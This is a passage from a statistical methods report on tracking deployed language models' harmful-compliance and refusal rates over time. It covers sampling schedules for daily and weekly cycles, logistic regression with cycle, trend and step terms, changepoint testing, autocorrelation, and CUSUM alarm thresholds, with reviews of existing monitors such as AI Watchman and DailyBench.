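Suppose the harmful-compliance rate is 2.2% on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, an average of 2.0% over the week. A run from Tuesday to Thursday would give 2.2%, and one from Friday to Sunday 1.73%. An evaluator who compared the two would see an apparent improvement caused only by the choice of days. Averaging over whole weeks avoids this. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues analyzed GardenBench results from August 17 to 31, 2026, which they describe as two weeks. That period is 15 days long and includes three Mondays but only two of each other day. The extra Monday has little effect on a 15-day average, but it would be easy to leave out.

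Separating cycles with similar periods can take much longer than a week. Two waves whose frequencies differ by $\Delta f$ take $1/\Delta f$ to drift a full cycle apart, and in a much shorter record they look like one wave whose size changes. This time is seven days for waves with periods of 24 and 21 hours, and about 26 days for periods of 7 and 5.5 days. Tschisgale and Wulff's full 88-day record was long enough to separate the second pair, but the 22-day segments they divided it into were not. Taking more answers per day reduces the noise but does not shorten these times.

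If a safety score followed the rise and fall in demand that Nixon and colleagues saw over one year, an evaluator with only six months of data could not tell a yearly cycle from a trend.

### Clock changes and holidays

People's working hours follow local clocks, so a cycle driven by demand moves by an hour in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) when the clocks change. Subtracting a 24-hour wave fitted before the change would leave an error of up to 26% of the wave's amplitude. The shift varies by region because Europe and the United States change their clocks on different dates, and China, India and Japan don't change them at all. The evaluator should therefore schedule and record everything in UTC, and re-estimate the cycle after a clock change.

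Published schedules can leave the local time unclear. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues give their starting time as 2 a.m. Eastern Standard Time, but New York is on daylight time in August, so the local time may have been 2 or 3 a.m. Tschisgale and Wulff give all times in Central European Summer Time, although Germany left it on October 26, 2025, before their series ended. A five-day discrepancy would hardly affect their results.

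Traffic on a holiday Monday is probably more like a Sunday's. The evaluator can mark public holidays in the provider's main markets in advance, leave them out when estimating the cycle, and run the same slots on a later Monday to keep the sample balanced. The holiday answers should still be used to monitor drift, since a new filter can go live on a holiday too.

### How many answers it takes to detect a cycle

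To test for a cycle at a frequency *f* chosen in advance, the analyst fits

$$y_t = \mu + a\cos(2\pi f t) + b\sin(2\pi f t),$$

where the amplitude is $A = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Two coefficients are necessary because the analyst doesn't know at what hour the cycle peaks. If *N* independent answers, each with variance $\sigma^2$, are spread evenly over the cycle, each coefficient has a variance of $2\sigma^2/N$. The test statistic is

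$$\frac{N(\hat a^2 + \hat b^2)}{2\sigma^2} ,$$

where the hats mark estimates. Without a cycle, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. With a real cycle, it does so 80% of the time once $NA^2/2\sigma^2$ reaches 9.63. Solving for *N* gives

$$N = \frac{19.3\,\sigma^2}{A^2} .$$

For a harmful-compliance rate of 2%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The table shows the smallest amplitude the panel can detect with 80% power at 240 answers a day. The last column allows for a correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same slot.

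| Length | Answers | Detectable amplitude, independent answers | Detectable amplitude, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 week | 1,680 | 1.50 points | 1.70 points |
| 4 weeks | 6,720 | 0.75 points | 0.85 points |
| 8 weeks | 13,440 | 0.53 points | 0.60 points |
| 16 weeks | 26,880 | 0.38 points | 0.43 points |
| 52 weeks | 87,360 | 0.21 points | 0.24 points |

An amplitude of 0.75 points is large for such a low rate, because harmful compliance then swings between 1.25% and 2.75%, more than doubling from the best hour to the worst. Halving the detectable amplitude takes four times as many answers. These figures are slightly pessimistic because they use the simple binomial variance. With the smaller variance of a fixed panel, 28 days of independent answers can detect an amplitude of about 0.68 points.

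The formula is for testing one frequency. An analyst who tests four frequencies, with a threshold of 1.25% for each, has to replace 19.3 with about 26.6. This raises the detectable amplitude after 28 days from 0.75 to 0.88 points. The formula also assumes that the answers cover the whole cycle.

### More slots or more answers per slot

An evaluator who collects a fixed 240 answers a day can take them in a few large slots or many small ones. If answers were fully independent, the choice would not affect the precision of the average. With a correlation of 0.01 within slots, four slots of 60 answers give the same precision as 151 independent answers, the usual eight slots of 30 give the same as 186, and 24 slots of ten give the same as 220. More slots also show the daily pattern in finer detail.

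Each slot may have a cost of its own, for example because someone has to check every run for failures. If this cost equals that of *h* answers and the correlation is *r*, the evaluator gets the most information for the money with about

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{h(1-r)}{r}}$$

answers per slot. With *r* = 0.01, slots of 30 are best if opening a slot costs as much as nine answers. If it costs almost nothing, hourly slots are better. The gain may be smaller than these figures suggest, since a disturbance that lasts all afternoon affects several neighboring slots. Hourly slots also slow down the rotation, because a prompt then needs 168 days to meet every hour of the week.

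Within a slot, sending different prompts is usually better than repeating one. Chauvin and colleagues found that asking five border inputs ten times each detected model changes better than asking one input 50 times. Their test looked for any change in a model, but using several prompts probably helps in safety evaluations too, because a particular change may not affect the responses to a single prompt.

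### How existing monitors sample

No published study appears to have measured refusals every day over several weeks. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two models and found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions. Measurements from two dates can show that versions differ, but not whether behavior also varies in cycles.

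*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which may be the longest-running effort to track refusals in detail. AI Watchman asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and counts how often they refuse. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. A new round starts every two weeks, queries each page once, and takes about ten days.

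This schedule can't reveal a daily or weekly cycle. A ten-day round covers some weekdays twice and others once. AI Watchman also queries DeepSeek only between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, when prices are lower. Those hours are 12:30 to 8:30 a.m. in China, so the results probably reflect DeepSeek's quietest hours. For OpenAI's models, AI Watchman uses a bulk-processing service, so OpenAI chooses exactly when the requests run. Spreading the pages over 14 days in random order would give every weekday equal weight at no extra cost and put about 28 pages in each three-hour slot.

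AI Watchman is better suited to finding large changes on particular topics. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one group of pages about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate on abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rate on the same pages then reached 30%. OpenAI had announced neither change. But these groups are small, and the rise for GPT-5 came from two pages. Responses to the same page also varied between rounds. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds and repeated them in others, which is more than the roughly 120 pages it refused in an average round.

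Dai and colleagues therefore reran several prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any regular round. The reruns show that the new refusals were repeatable, and that one query per page can miss a page the model usually refuses. They are weaker evidence that the model changed, because there are no 100-run results from before September to compare them with. The timing of any change is also uncertain, because AI Watchman labels each answer with the date its round finished. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible link to a Texas bill on abortion medication that passed on September 3, but some answers dated September 2 may come from late August.

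DailyBench had a better schedule for finding cycles. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Four readings a day are enough to follow a 24-hour wave, and 40 days include five full weeks. One run a day, rotating through the same four times, would have given as many readings at each time and covered 160 days for the same $200. A complete GardenBench run costs about $50, so Cummins-Mburu and colleagues test the more expensive models less than once a day.

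Public dashboards sample often but don't always account for periodic effects. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes sending seven prompts every four hours and looking for changes from one run to the next. Any daily cycle will look like drift when a morning run is compared with an afternoon run. It would be safer to compare each run with one from the same hour a week earlier. *Did They Nerf Claude?* removed 21 results from runs that hit the subscription's weekly usage cap or partly failed. Runs tend to hit a weekly cap late in the subscription week, so the missing results may fall mostly on the same weekdays.

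Tschisgale and Wulff rightly advise covering whole weeks and repeating each measurement. But they accept evenly spaced daily measurements as a minimum. These all fall at the same hour, so they hide any daily cycle and bias the average. The minimum should be one measurement a day at a changing hour, or three a day at fixed hours.

### A dense pilot or steady sampling

An evaluator can spread a fixed number of answers evenly over the study or begin with a pilot, a short period of dense sampling. Over 24 weeks, the steady schedule of 240 answers a day collects 40,320 answers. A pilot could collect half of them in the first four weeks, at 720 a day in hourly slots, leaving 144 a day for the other 20 weeks.

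If answers are independent, the pilot can detect a daily cycle with an amplitude as small as 0.43 points after four weeks, compared with 0.75 points for steady sampling. It also gives early estimates of which prompts are risky and how strongly answers within a slot are correlated. By the end of the 24 weeks, both schedules have collected the same number of answers, so both can detect an amplitude of about 0.31 points. The sparse phase collects 40% fewer answers a day than steady sampling, so detecting a small step during it would take about two-thirds longer.

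After a pilot, the sparse phase should still rotate through every slot of the week. The cycle then cancels out of the average even if the pilot measured it incorrectly, and evaluators can use the later answers to check whether it has changed. Sampling only at a convenient hour and correcting the result with the fitted cycle is risky, because the cycle may change when the provider adds hardware or the clocks go back, and the error from the outdated correction would then look like drift.

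Steady sampling is therefore the better choice if the main purpose is to detect drift. A pilot is worth running if, for example, a company needs the busy-hour rate soon to decide whether to use the model during office hours.

Cheap probes let evaluators sample often without spending much of the safety budget. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly log-probability checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for an hourly test of 100 algebra questions. They suggest using the checks to decide when to start a more thorough test. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes a similar mix, with an hourly probe for sharp drops, coding tests every four hours, and reasoning tests once a day. If a probe triggers extra safety tests, the evaluator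 should keep those answers out of the regular series. Otherwise, hours that looked suspicious will count more than the rest.

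## Fitting the cycle, the trend and the step

The simplest way to keep a cycle from looking like drift is to compare only answers collected at the same hours. This can show whether a score changed between two periods, but not when it changed or whether it changed gradually. To find that out, the analyst needs a model with a cycle, a trend and a step. Logistic regression is the best default for rare events such as harmful compliance. No model can separate the cycle, trend and step if the record is too short or the sampling too uneven.

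### Comparing matching hours

Suppose a model's harmful-compliance rate is always 2.75% during the busy half of the day and 1.25% during the quiet half. An evaluator takes two samples of 1,680 answers each, a month apart. By accident, 80% of the first sample comes from quiet hours and 80% of the second from busy hours.

| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quiet hours | 1.25% of 1,344 answers | 1.25% of 336 answers |
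| Busy hours | 2.75% of 336 answers | 2.75% of 1,344 answers |
| All answers pooled | 1.55% | 2.45% |
| Both halves weighted equally | 2.00% | 2.00% |

The pooled rate rises by 0.9 points, or 1.9 standard errors, although the model's behavior is the same. With four times as many answers, the false rise would be 3.7 standard errors. The matched estimate avoids it by taking the difference within each hour *h* and then averaging:

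$$\hat D = \sum_h w_h\,(\hat p_{2h} - \hat p_{1h}) .$$

The weights $w_h$ add up to 1 and are the same for both samples. In the example both differences are zero, so $\hat D$ is zero apart from sampling noise.

Matching can't restore the precision lost to uneven sampling. The standard error of $\hat D$ is 0.60 points here, and it would have been 0.48 if each sample had been half busy and half quiet. If one sample has no answers from a given hour, the analyst can't match that hour.

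Epidemiologists use the same idea to keep the seasons from distorting comparisons between days, but the result can depend on how closely the days are matched. Barnett, Baker and Dobson (2012), in *Analysing Seasonal Data*, compared days within the same 28-day block to see whether ozone affected cardiovascular deaths in Los Angeles. More ozone seemed to go with slightly fewer deaths (p = 0.047), probably because ozone peaks in summer, when fewer people die, and the 28-day blocks had not fully removed the seasonal effect. When they also matched days on temperature to within one degree Fahrenheit, the apparent benefit disappeared, but the number of comparison days for each day with deaths fell from 23.2 to 5.6.

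For the 240-prompt panel, matching on the eight daily slots is reasonable, or on all 56 slots of the week if weekends differ. Matching on the prompt as well would leave almost nothing to compare, because the rotation brings a prompt back to the same slot of the week only once in 56 days. A regression can adjust for the prompt and the hour together.

### A regression with all the parts

Let *p* be the probability that prompt *i* elicits compliance at time *t*, measured in days from midnight UTC on a Monday. The model is

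$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_i + c(t) + g(t) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[t \ge \tau] + u_s ,$$

with the periodic component

$$c(t) = (a_1 + a_3 w_t)\cos 2\pi t + (b_1 + b_3 w_t)\sin 2\pi t + a_2\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7} + b_2\sin\frac{2\pi t}{7} .$$

The left side is the log-odds of compliance. It can take any value, so the fitted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for sampling noise because the model treats each answer as a random draw, with probability *p* of compliance.

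The term $\alpha_i$ gives each prompt its own level, so the score doesn't shift just because a risky prompt failed to return an answer. A prompt that never elicits compliance has no effect on the other estimates. The 24 risky prompts in the panel of 240 therefore supply nearly all the information.

The coefficients $a_1$ and $b_1$ describe the daily cycle on weekdays. The indicator $w_t$ is 1 on Saturday and Sunday and 0 otherwise, so $a_3$ and $b_3$ let the daily cycle have a different size and peak time on weekends. *cosinoRmixedeffects*, a software package for daily rhythms in heart-rate data, uses the same method to let the rhythm differ between groups. The last two terms of $c(t)$ form a seven-day wave, which raises or lowers whole days.

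The trend $g(t)$ can be a straight line or a smooth curve with few bends. The step has size $\delta$ and occurs on date $\tau$. If the trend can bend every few days, it will fit the step as a steep ramp at $\tau$, leaving none of the change to $\delta$.

The term $u_s$ is a random shift shared by all answers in slot *s*, such as the effect of a filter that failed for an hour. Leaving it out would make the standard errors too small. If a provider puts the date into a hidden prompt, the analyst should add a similar term for each day.

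A model of slot totals can instead use the beta-binomial distribution, which gives each slot its own random rate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies this distribution to differences between test questions. For slots, it gives exactly the variance factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* that applies to correlated answers.

Four weeks of data contain only about 134 compliant answers for estimating 32 coefficients: 24 prompt levels, six cycle coefficients, a slope and a step. That is about four answers per coefficient, too few for stable estimates. Treating the levels of the risky prompts as random draws from one distribution helps, because it pulls extreme estimates toward the average. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) does this for companies when monitoring sick leave. GLMMcosinor, a package in the rOpenSci collection of research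 software, fits regressions with several waves and random terms like these.

### Reading the amplitude and the step

For weekdays, the amplitude and the time of the peak are

$$A = \sqrt{a_1^2 + b_1^2}, \qquad t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,\text{atan2}(b_1, a_1),$$

where atan2 is the version of the arctangent that takes account of both signs. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ are both −0.345, the amplitude is 0.49 and the peak is at 3 p.m. The ordinary arctangent of $b_1/a_1$ would give 3 a.m., the lowest point of the cycle. Cornelissen (2014), in *Cosinor-based rhythmometry*, a guide to fitting biological rhythms, also stresses that the signs determine the correct answer.

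This amplitude is in log-odds. It makes the chance of compliance on a typical risky prompt vary from 12.5% to 27.5%, so the panel's rate varies from 1.25% to 2.75%.

An estimated amplitude is never negative, so noise alone makes it positive. Over four weeks of the 240-prompt panel, a model with no cycle would show an average estimated amplitude of 0.3 percentage points. A joint confidence region for the two coefficients is more informative than the amplitude alone. Cornelissen draws this region as an ellipse. If it covers the point where both coefficients are zero, the data are consistent with no cycle.

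Tschisgale and Wulff fitted waves like these to the whole GPT-4o series, but only to find the timing of each peak. The fitted amplitudes would be a useful check on those from the spectrum. At a frequency chosen in advance, noise alone would produce an average amplitude of about 0.006, compared with the reported 0.014 to 0.017.

The step $\delta$ is a change in log-odds, and its size depends on whether the regression includes prompt terms. If the panel's rate doubles from 2% to 4% because the risky prompts go from 20% to 40%, then $\delta$ is 0.98, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. A regression without the prompt terms would estimate 0.71 for the same change, because it compares the odds at 2% and 4%. Both estimates are correct, but readers will find percentage points easier to use. To get them, the analyst predicts every prompt's rate in every slot of the week, with and without the step,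 averages each set of predictions, and subtracts one average from the other.

### Testing for the cycle

The analyst has to test a cycle's cosine and sine coefficients together, because their individual values depend on the arbitrary choice of time zero.

The usual test is to fit the model with and without the periodic terms and double the difference in log-likelihood, a measure of how well each version fits. When the test covers all six coefficients of $c(t)$ and the periods are fixed in advance, the result exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time if there is no cycle. Detecting a pure daily wave with this test takes about 41% more answers than with a test of the daily wave alone.

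A real cycle may rise quickly and fall slowly, which one sine wave can't reproduce. In the Los Angeles data, deaths rose faster before winter than they fell afterward, and Barnett and colleagues found that a seasonal pattern remained after they fitted a single wave. Adding a second wave with half the period often solves this. Cornelissen shows that a 24-hour wave was a poor fit to seven days of a woman's blood pressure data, and that adding a 12-hour wave corrected this.

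*Automating Data Monitoring* (2019) chooses the number of waves from the data while searching for breaks. The number of readings per cycle sets the maximum, which for eight slots a day is three waves, with periods of 24, 12 and 8 hours.

### Why rare events need methods for counts

With three risky prompts in each slot of 30, the slot's harmful-compliance rate can only be 0%, 3.3%, 6.7% or 10%, as long as the other 27 stay safe. It will be zero in 51% of slots. Many standard methods assume continuous measurements that scatter evenly around their average, and data like these violate that assumption enough to affect the conclusions.

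The usual limit of three standard deviations above the average would flag any slot in which all three risky prompts elicited compliance. That happens by chance in 0.8% of slots, or about once every 16 days. If the data were bell-shaped, a slot would exceed the limit by chance about once every 93 days. The lower limit would be below zero, so it could not flag any slot as unusually safe.

The variance also rises with the rate. It is more than twice as large at 2.75% as at 1.25%, so a method that assumes constant noise gives the busy hours too much weight. Taking logarithms doesn't fix this when half the values are zero.

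A linear model can even predict impossible values. *Reported clinical breast examination activity in Bangladesh, 2019–2025* fits monthly examination counts with a straight-line model that allows for a break, and notes that its predictions can fall below zero in low-volume months. A linear trend fitted to a 2% compliance rate could also go negative. These problems fade as counts grow, and weekly totals of 34 or more compliant answers are large enough for an ordinary z-test.

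### Other ways to separate the parts

Some alternatives to the regression are easier to use, and a few suit particular kinds of data better. The most familiar is STL (Seasonal-Trend decomposition using Loess), which estimates the periodic component by smoothing the values that share a position in the cycle. It then subtracts that component and smooths the rest to estimate the trend.

STL can handle only one cycle. *MSTL* (2021) describes a newer version that handles several. *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* (2026), a study of retail demand, explains that MSTL extracts the cycles one after another. In tests on simulated and altered real data, MSTL did about as well as more complex methods and took less computing time.

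Both versions are good for plotting an evenly spaced series with hundreds of answers per reading, such as an honesty rate near 50%. They are a poor choice for harmful compliance because, after four weeks, the average for one slot of the week is based on 120 answers from the panel and has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is larger than the cycle. Both versions also smooth a step into a ramp.

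According to its CRAN manual, *Breaks for Additive Season and Trend*, BFAST also detects abrupt changes in both the trend and the seasonal component. Researchers developed it largely for satellite images. Its project page shows a pine plantation measured every 16 days, with three abrupt changes in the trend and a confidence interval for the date of each. BFAST would suit a long, regular record of a nearly continuous safety score, such as a judge's average rating from 0 to 100.

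When readings come at irregular times, the analyst can fit a cosine and a sine at each of many frequencies and plot the amplitudes. With evenly spaced data, this gives the same result as a power spectrum. The plot is a good way to notice an unexpected cycle, perhaps from a job that runs every five hours, but Cornelissen advises confirming any such cycle in new data.

State-space models let the level and the cycle change gradually, and update the estimates with each reading. Barnett and colleagues used one to examine whether the winter peak in deaths was shrinking. Its amplitude ranged from about 230 deaths in 1989 to about 180 in 1995 but did not decline steadily. Their software needs evenly spaced readings, and users need some trial and error to set how fast the cycle may change. For counts, *Modulation models for seasonal time series and incidence tables* (2008) similarly lets the sine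 and cosine coefficients of a regression vary smoothly. These models are worth the extra work when a record covers many months and the provider has probably added hardware during that time.

Disease surveillance has the most in common with safety monitoring, because health agencies also watch for rises in rare events that have trends and seasons. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes Farrington Flexible, a widely used method that models the logarithm of the expected weekly count as a trend plus a seasonal level, and compares the current count with an upper limit.

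*Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* reports that organisms range in frequency from about one case in a thousand weeks to a thousand cases a week, so a detection method has to work at both extremes, and many do not. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 algorithms on simulated data and found false positive rates from 0.7% to 59.9%.

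These methods also need adapting to a fixed panel. Farrington Flexible sets its limit with the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is always larger than its mean. Because the panel is fixed, its daily count of compliant answers has a mean of 4.8 but a variance of only 3.84, so the limit would be too high and the method would miss some real increases. A Poisson model sets the variance equal to the mean, so its standard error would be 2.7 times too large for a refusal rate of 86%.

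### Estimating a step

If the provider announces an update, the evaluator can compare the week before it with the week after. At 240 answers a day, each week has 1,680 answers. If the harmful-compliance rate rises from 2% to 4%, the expected z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) is

$$\frac{0.04 - 0.02}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1680} + \dfrac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1680}}} = \frac{0.0200}{0.00588} = 3.4 .$$

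If nothing had changed, chance would produce a z-score at least this large in either direction about 0.07% of the time. With the usual threshold of 1.96, the evaluator would detect about 93% of such doublings. A correlation of 0.01 between answers from the same slot would reduce the z-score to 3.0.

If nobody knows the date, the analyst has to try every possible date and keep the one with the strongest evidence, which gives chance many more opportunities. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, describe a standard test that allows for this search. It adds up the deviations from the overall average and takes the largest total:

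$$R = \max_k \frac{\left|\sum_{j=1}^{k}(z_j - \bar z)\right|}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $z_j$ is the label of the *j*-th answer in order of time, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one label. Without a change, the total moves away from zero and returns to it at the end of the record, and its largest value exceeds 1.36 5% of the time. For a doubling in the middle of a two-week record, *R* is about 1.70, which chance alone would reach 0.6% of the time. The search therefore makes a chance result about nine times as likely.

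Searching a longer record for a step requires even stronger evidence. Suppose an evaluator has 24 weeks of data and, for every possible date, compares the week before with the week after. The threshold then rises from 1.96 to about 3.5, so a z-score of 3.4 falls just short, and the evaluator would detect only about half of all doublings. Detecting 93% again would take roughly twice as many answers on each side of the step.

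The test based on *R* isn't a good substitute here because it is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the record. If the rate doubled one week before the end of the 24 weeks, *R* would be only about 1.12. Repeating an ordinary test as data arrive is also a search over dates. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that this practice gave false alarms on 75% of data streams without drift.

If the score has a cycle, both models compared in the search should include it. Grantham and colleagues describe a test that fits the seasonal pattern with and without a step at each date and keeps the largest improvement in fit. For rare events, simulation is the safest way to set the test's threshold. The analyst fits the regression without a step, uses it to generate 1,000 artificial records on the same schedule, and runs the full search on each. A step in the real data counts as significant if it improves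 the fit by more than the largest improvement found in 95% of the artificial records.

Other tests are designed for counts. *Change-point analysis for binomial autoregressive model with application to price stability counts* (Sheng, Liu and Kang, 2024) estimates the number and dates of breaks in counts with a fixed maximum, such as compliant answers out of 30. *Testing for parameter change in general integer-valued time series* (2016) also covers series of yes-or-no outcomes. Sheng and colleagues' model assumes constant parameters between breaks, so an analyst should give it daily or weekly totals, which average out the daily cycle.

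Even a clear step has an uncertain date. When the score doubles from 2% to 4% at 240 answers a day, the 95% confidence interval for the date extends about three days either side of the best estimate. If the provider's changelog lists two updates in the same week, the score alone probably won't show which one caused the step.

### Testing a date that the data suggested

An analyst who notices a jump on a chart and then runs an ordinary test at that date is using the same data twice. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance*, warn that this biases the test and can make p-values too small. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016) demonstrates the problem with 100 simulated points and one true break. With the method tuned to find two breaks, an ordinary z-test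 gave small p-values for both the true break and the false one. A corrected test that accounted for how the breaks were selected gave a small p-value only for the true break.

The estimated step is also likely to be too large, because the analyst chose the date at which the difference looked largest. To correct for this, the analyst can use the existing data to find the date, then collect another week of answers to estimate the new level. A date from a changelog avoids the bias, provided the analyst didn't pick it from a long list because it matched the chart.

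### Telling a step from a trend

A steady rise and a single jump can look similar in noisy data. A step in the middle of a record shares 75% of its variance with a straight line, so adding a linear trend to the fit doubles the standard error of the step. With one week of data on each side of the step, the z-score would fall from 3.4 to 1.7. Bringing it back to 3.4 would take four weeks on each side.

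Leaving the trend out of the model gives a more precise answer, but it may be wrong. *Changepoint Detection* (Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2021) analyzed annual temperatures in central England from 1659 to 2020. A model that allowed only steps found seven, and the last few were successive rises that followed the warming trend. A model that allowed the slope to change found only three breaks.

Analysts often choose between such models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

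$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln n ,$$

where *L* is the likelihood, *k* the number of estimated coefficients and *n* the number of observations. A lower value is better. Shi and colleagues simulated 500 series with a gentle trend, and the BIC chose the correct model in only 18% of them. It usually preferred steps. They recommend including a trend whenever there is any reason to suspect one.

When the date is known, the analyst can allow for a change in both level and slope. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* gives the standard form:

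$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - \tau) D_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

$D_t$ is 0 before the date $\tau$ and 1 afterward, so $\beta_2$ is the jump and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. If a provider gradually moved traffic to a new filter, the slope would change first and the series would reach a new level later. For harmful compliance, the model should use the same terms on the log-odds scale.

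### Telling a changed cycle from a changed level

Suppose the harmful-compliance rate in busy hours rises from 2.75% to 3.75%, while the quiet-hour rate stays at 1.25%. The average rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. A statistical model with a fixed cycle would fit a step that applies at all hours, which would mislead anyone looking for the cause. An evaluator who sampled only in busy hours would report a step of one percentage point, and one who sampled only in quiet hours would report no change.

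*Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) notes that an unusual season can look like a break in models that assume the same seasonal pattern every year. To address this, it gives each year its own sine and cosine terms. For an API, the analyst can let the daily cycle differ before and after the step, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. This works only if the evaluator sampled all hours of the day in both periods.

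### Records of only a few weeks

One week of data can't separate a weekly cycle from a trend or a step. Over exactly one week, a straight line shares up to 61% of its variance with a seven-day wave. The maximum falls to 15% over two weeks and 7% over three.

Two weeks of data are therefore the minimum, but a single unusual weekend would still make up half the weekend evidence for a weekly cycle. With three weeks, the analyst can leave out one weekend at a time and check whether the pattern survives. A separate daily cycle for weekends takes longer to estimate, since only two days in seven contribute to it. Even after four weeks, the smallest amplitude that the weekend answers from the 240-prompt panel can reveal is 1.4 points at best. With a short record, it is better to drop $a_3$ and $b_3$ and report that the data can't show whether the daily cycle differs on weekends.

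### Autocorrelated errors

When readings are autocorrelated, a high value tends to follow another high value, which produces runs of high or low readings that resemble steps. Grantham and colleagues report an autocorrelation of about 0.53 in global temperatures. Once an analysis accounts for this autocorrelation, an apparent acceleration of warming after the 1970s is no longer significant, and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

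Weaker autocorrelation can still have a substantial effect on a safety score. If the correlation between neighboring daily averages is 0.2 and fades quickly at longer lags, the standard error of a long-run average grows by about 22%, which would shrink a z-score of 3.4 to 2.8.

*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) points out that ignoring autocorrelation can lead a method to find too many breaks or too few. But a real step also creates autocorrelation. A step from 2% to 4% halfway through a long record would give the panel's daily averages an autocorrelation of about 0.45, even if the answers were independent. An analyst who estimated autocorrelation first, without a step in the model, could mistake the step for autocorrelated noise. It is better to estimate autocorrelation from the residuals after fitting the cycle, the trend and any plausible step.

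The problem is probably milder for safety scores than for temperatures, because most of the variation in a small sample of answers is sampling noise, which is independent from one sample to the next. This was true of the GPT-4o data, but Tschisgale and Wulff still allowed for correlations lasting up to seven days when they tested for a trend, a sensible precaution with little downside. As evaluators collect more answers per slot, the sampling noise shrinks, and any slow, irregular changes in the served system will account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

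## Setting alarms with a known false-alarm rate

A monitor has to decide every day, from the answers so far, whether to alert someone, while a regression can use the finished record. Any monitor that can detect a change will sometimes raise a false alarm, but the evaluator can decide in advance how often that should happen. CUSUM, the usual tool for yes-or-no labels, adds up evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. On the 240-prompt panel, it can detect a doubling of harmful compliance within a week, with less than one false alarm a year. This performance holds only if the answers are close to independent and the evaluator has measured the baseline well.

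### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if the evaluator runs it once. An evaluator who runs it on each day's new answers should expect about 18 false alarms a year, and has a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this as a trap for anyone who checks a deployed model daily. A stricter threshold only delays the first false alarm. Even at 0.1%, the chance of at least one within a year is 31%.

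Many dashboards retest a rolling window after every new observation, which fails in the same way. Li applied a rolling z-test at the 5% level to streams of only 240 scores each from an unchanged judge model, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in a second. When Li introduced a change, the test raised an alarm before the change happened in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

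Li also tested a classical detector, Page–Hinkley, with a threshold set on 60 separate streams without drift. Its false-alarm rates were 8% and 3%, within Li's 10% limit, but it detected a subtle real change of judge in only 8% and 40% of runs. Li's detector, an e-process, raised false alarms on 3% of streams and detected the same change in 97% and 83% of runs.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

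CUSUM compares two possible rates, $p_0$ before a change and $p_1$ after it. Each answer adds the logarithm of how much more probable its label is under $p_1$ than under $p_0$:

$$L = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if the model complies,} \\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The monitor keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero,

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + L_n),$$

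and alarms when $S_n$ reaches a threshold *h*. Without the floor at zero, months of good behavior would build up a large negative total, and a real change would first have to cancel it.

For a rate that doubles from 2% to 4%, a compliant answer adds ln 2 = 0.693 and any other answer adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. One compliant answer therefore outweighs about 33 others. While the true rate is 2%, the average increment is

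$$0.02 \times 0.693 - 0.98 \times 0.0206 = -0.0063 ,$$

so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 4%, the average is

$$0.04 \times 0.693 - 0.96 \times 0.0206 = +0.0079 ,$$

and the sum climbs by about 1.9 a day.

With a threshold of $h$, the mean number of answers before a false alarm (the average run length) is at least $e^h$. A threshold of ln 100,000 = 11.5 therefore gives an average of at least 100,000 answers, or 417 days at 240 answers a day. The detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average increment after the change, or 11.5/0.0079 ≈ 1,450 answers, which takes about six days.

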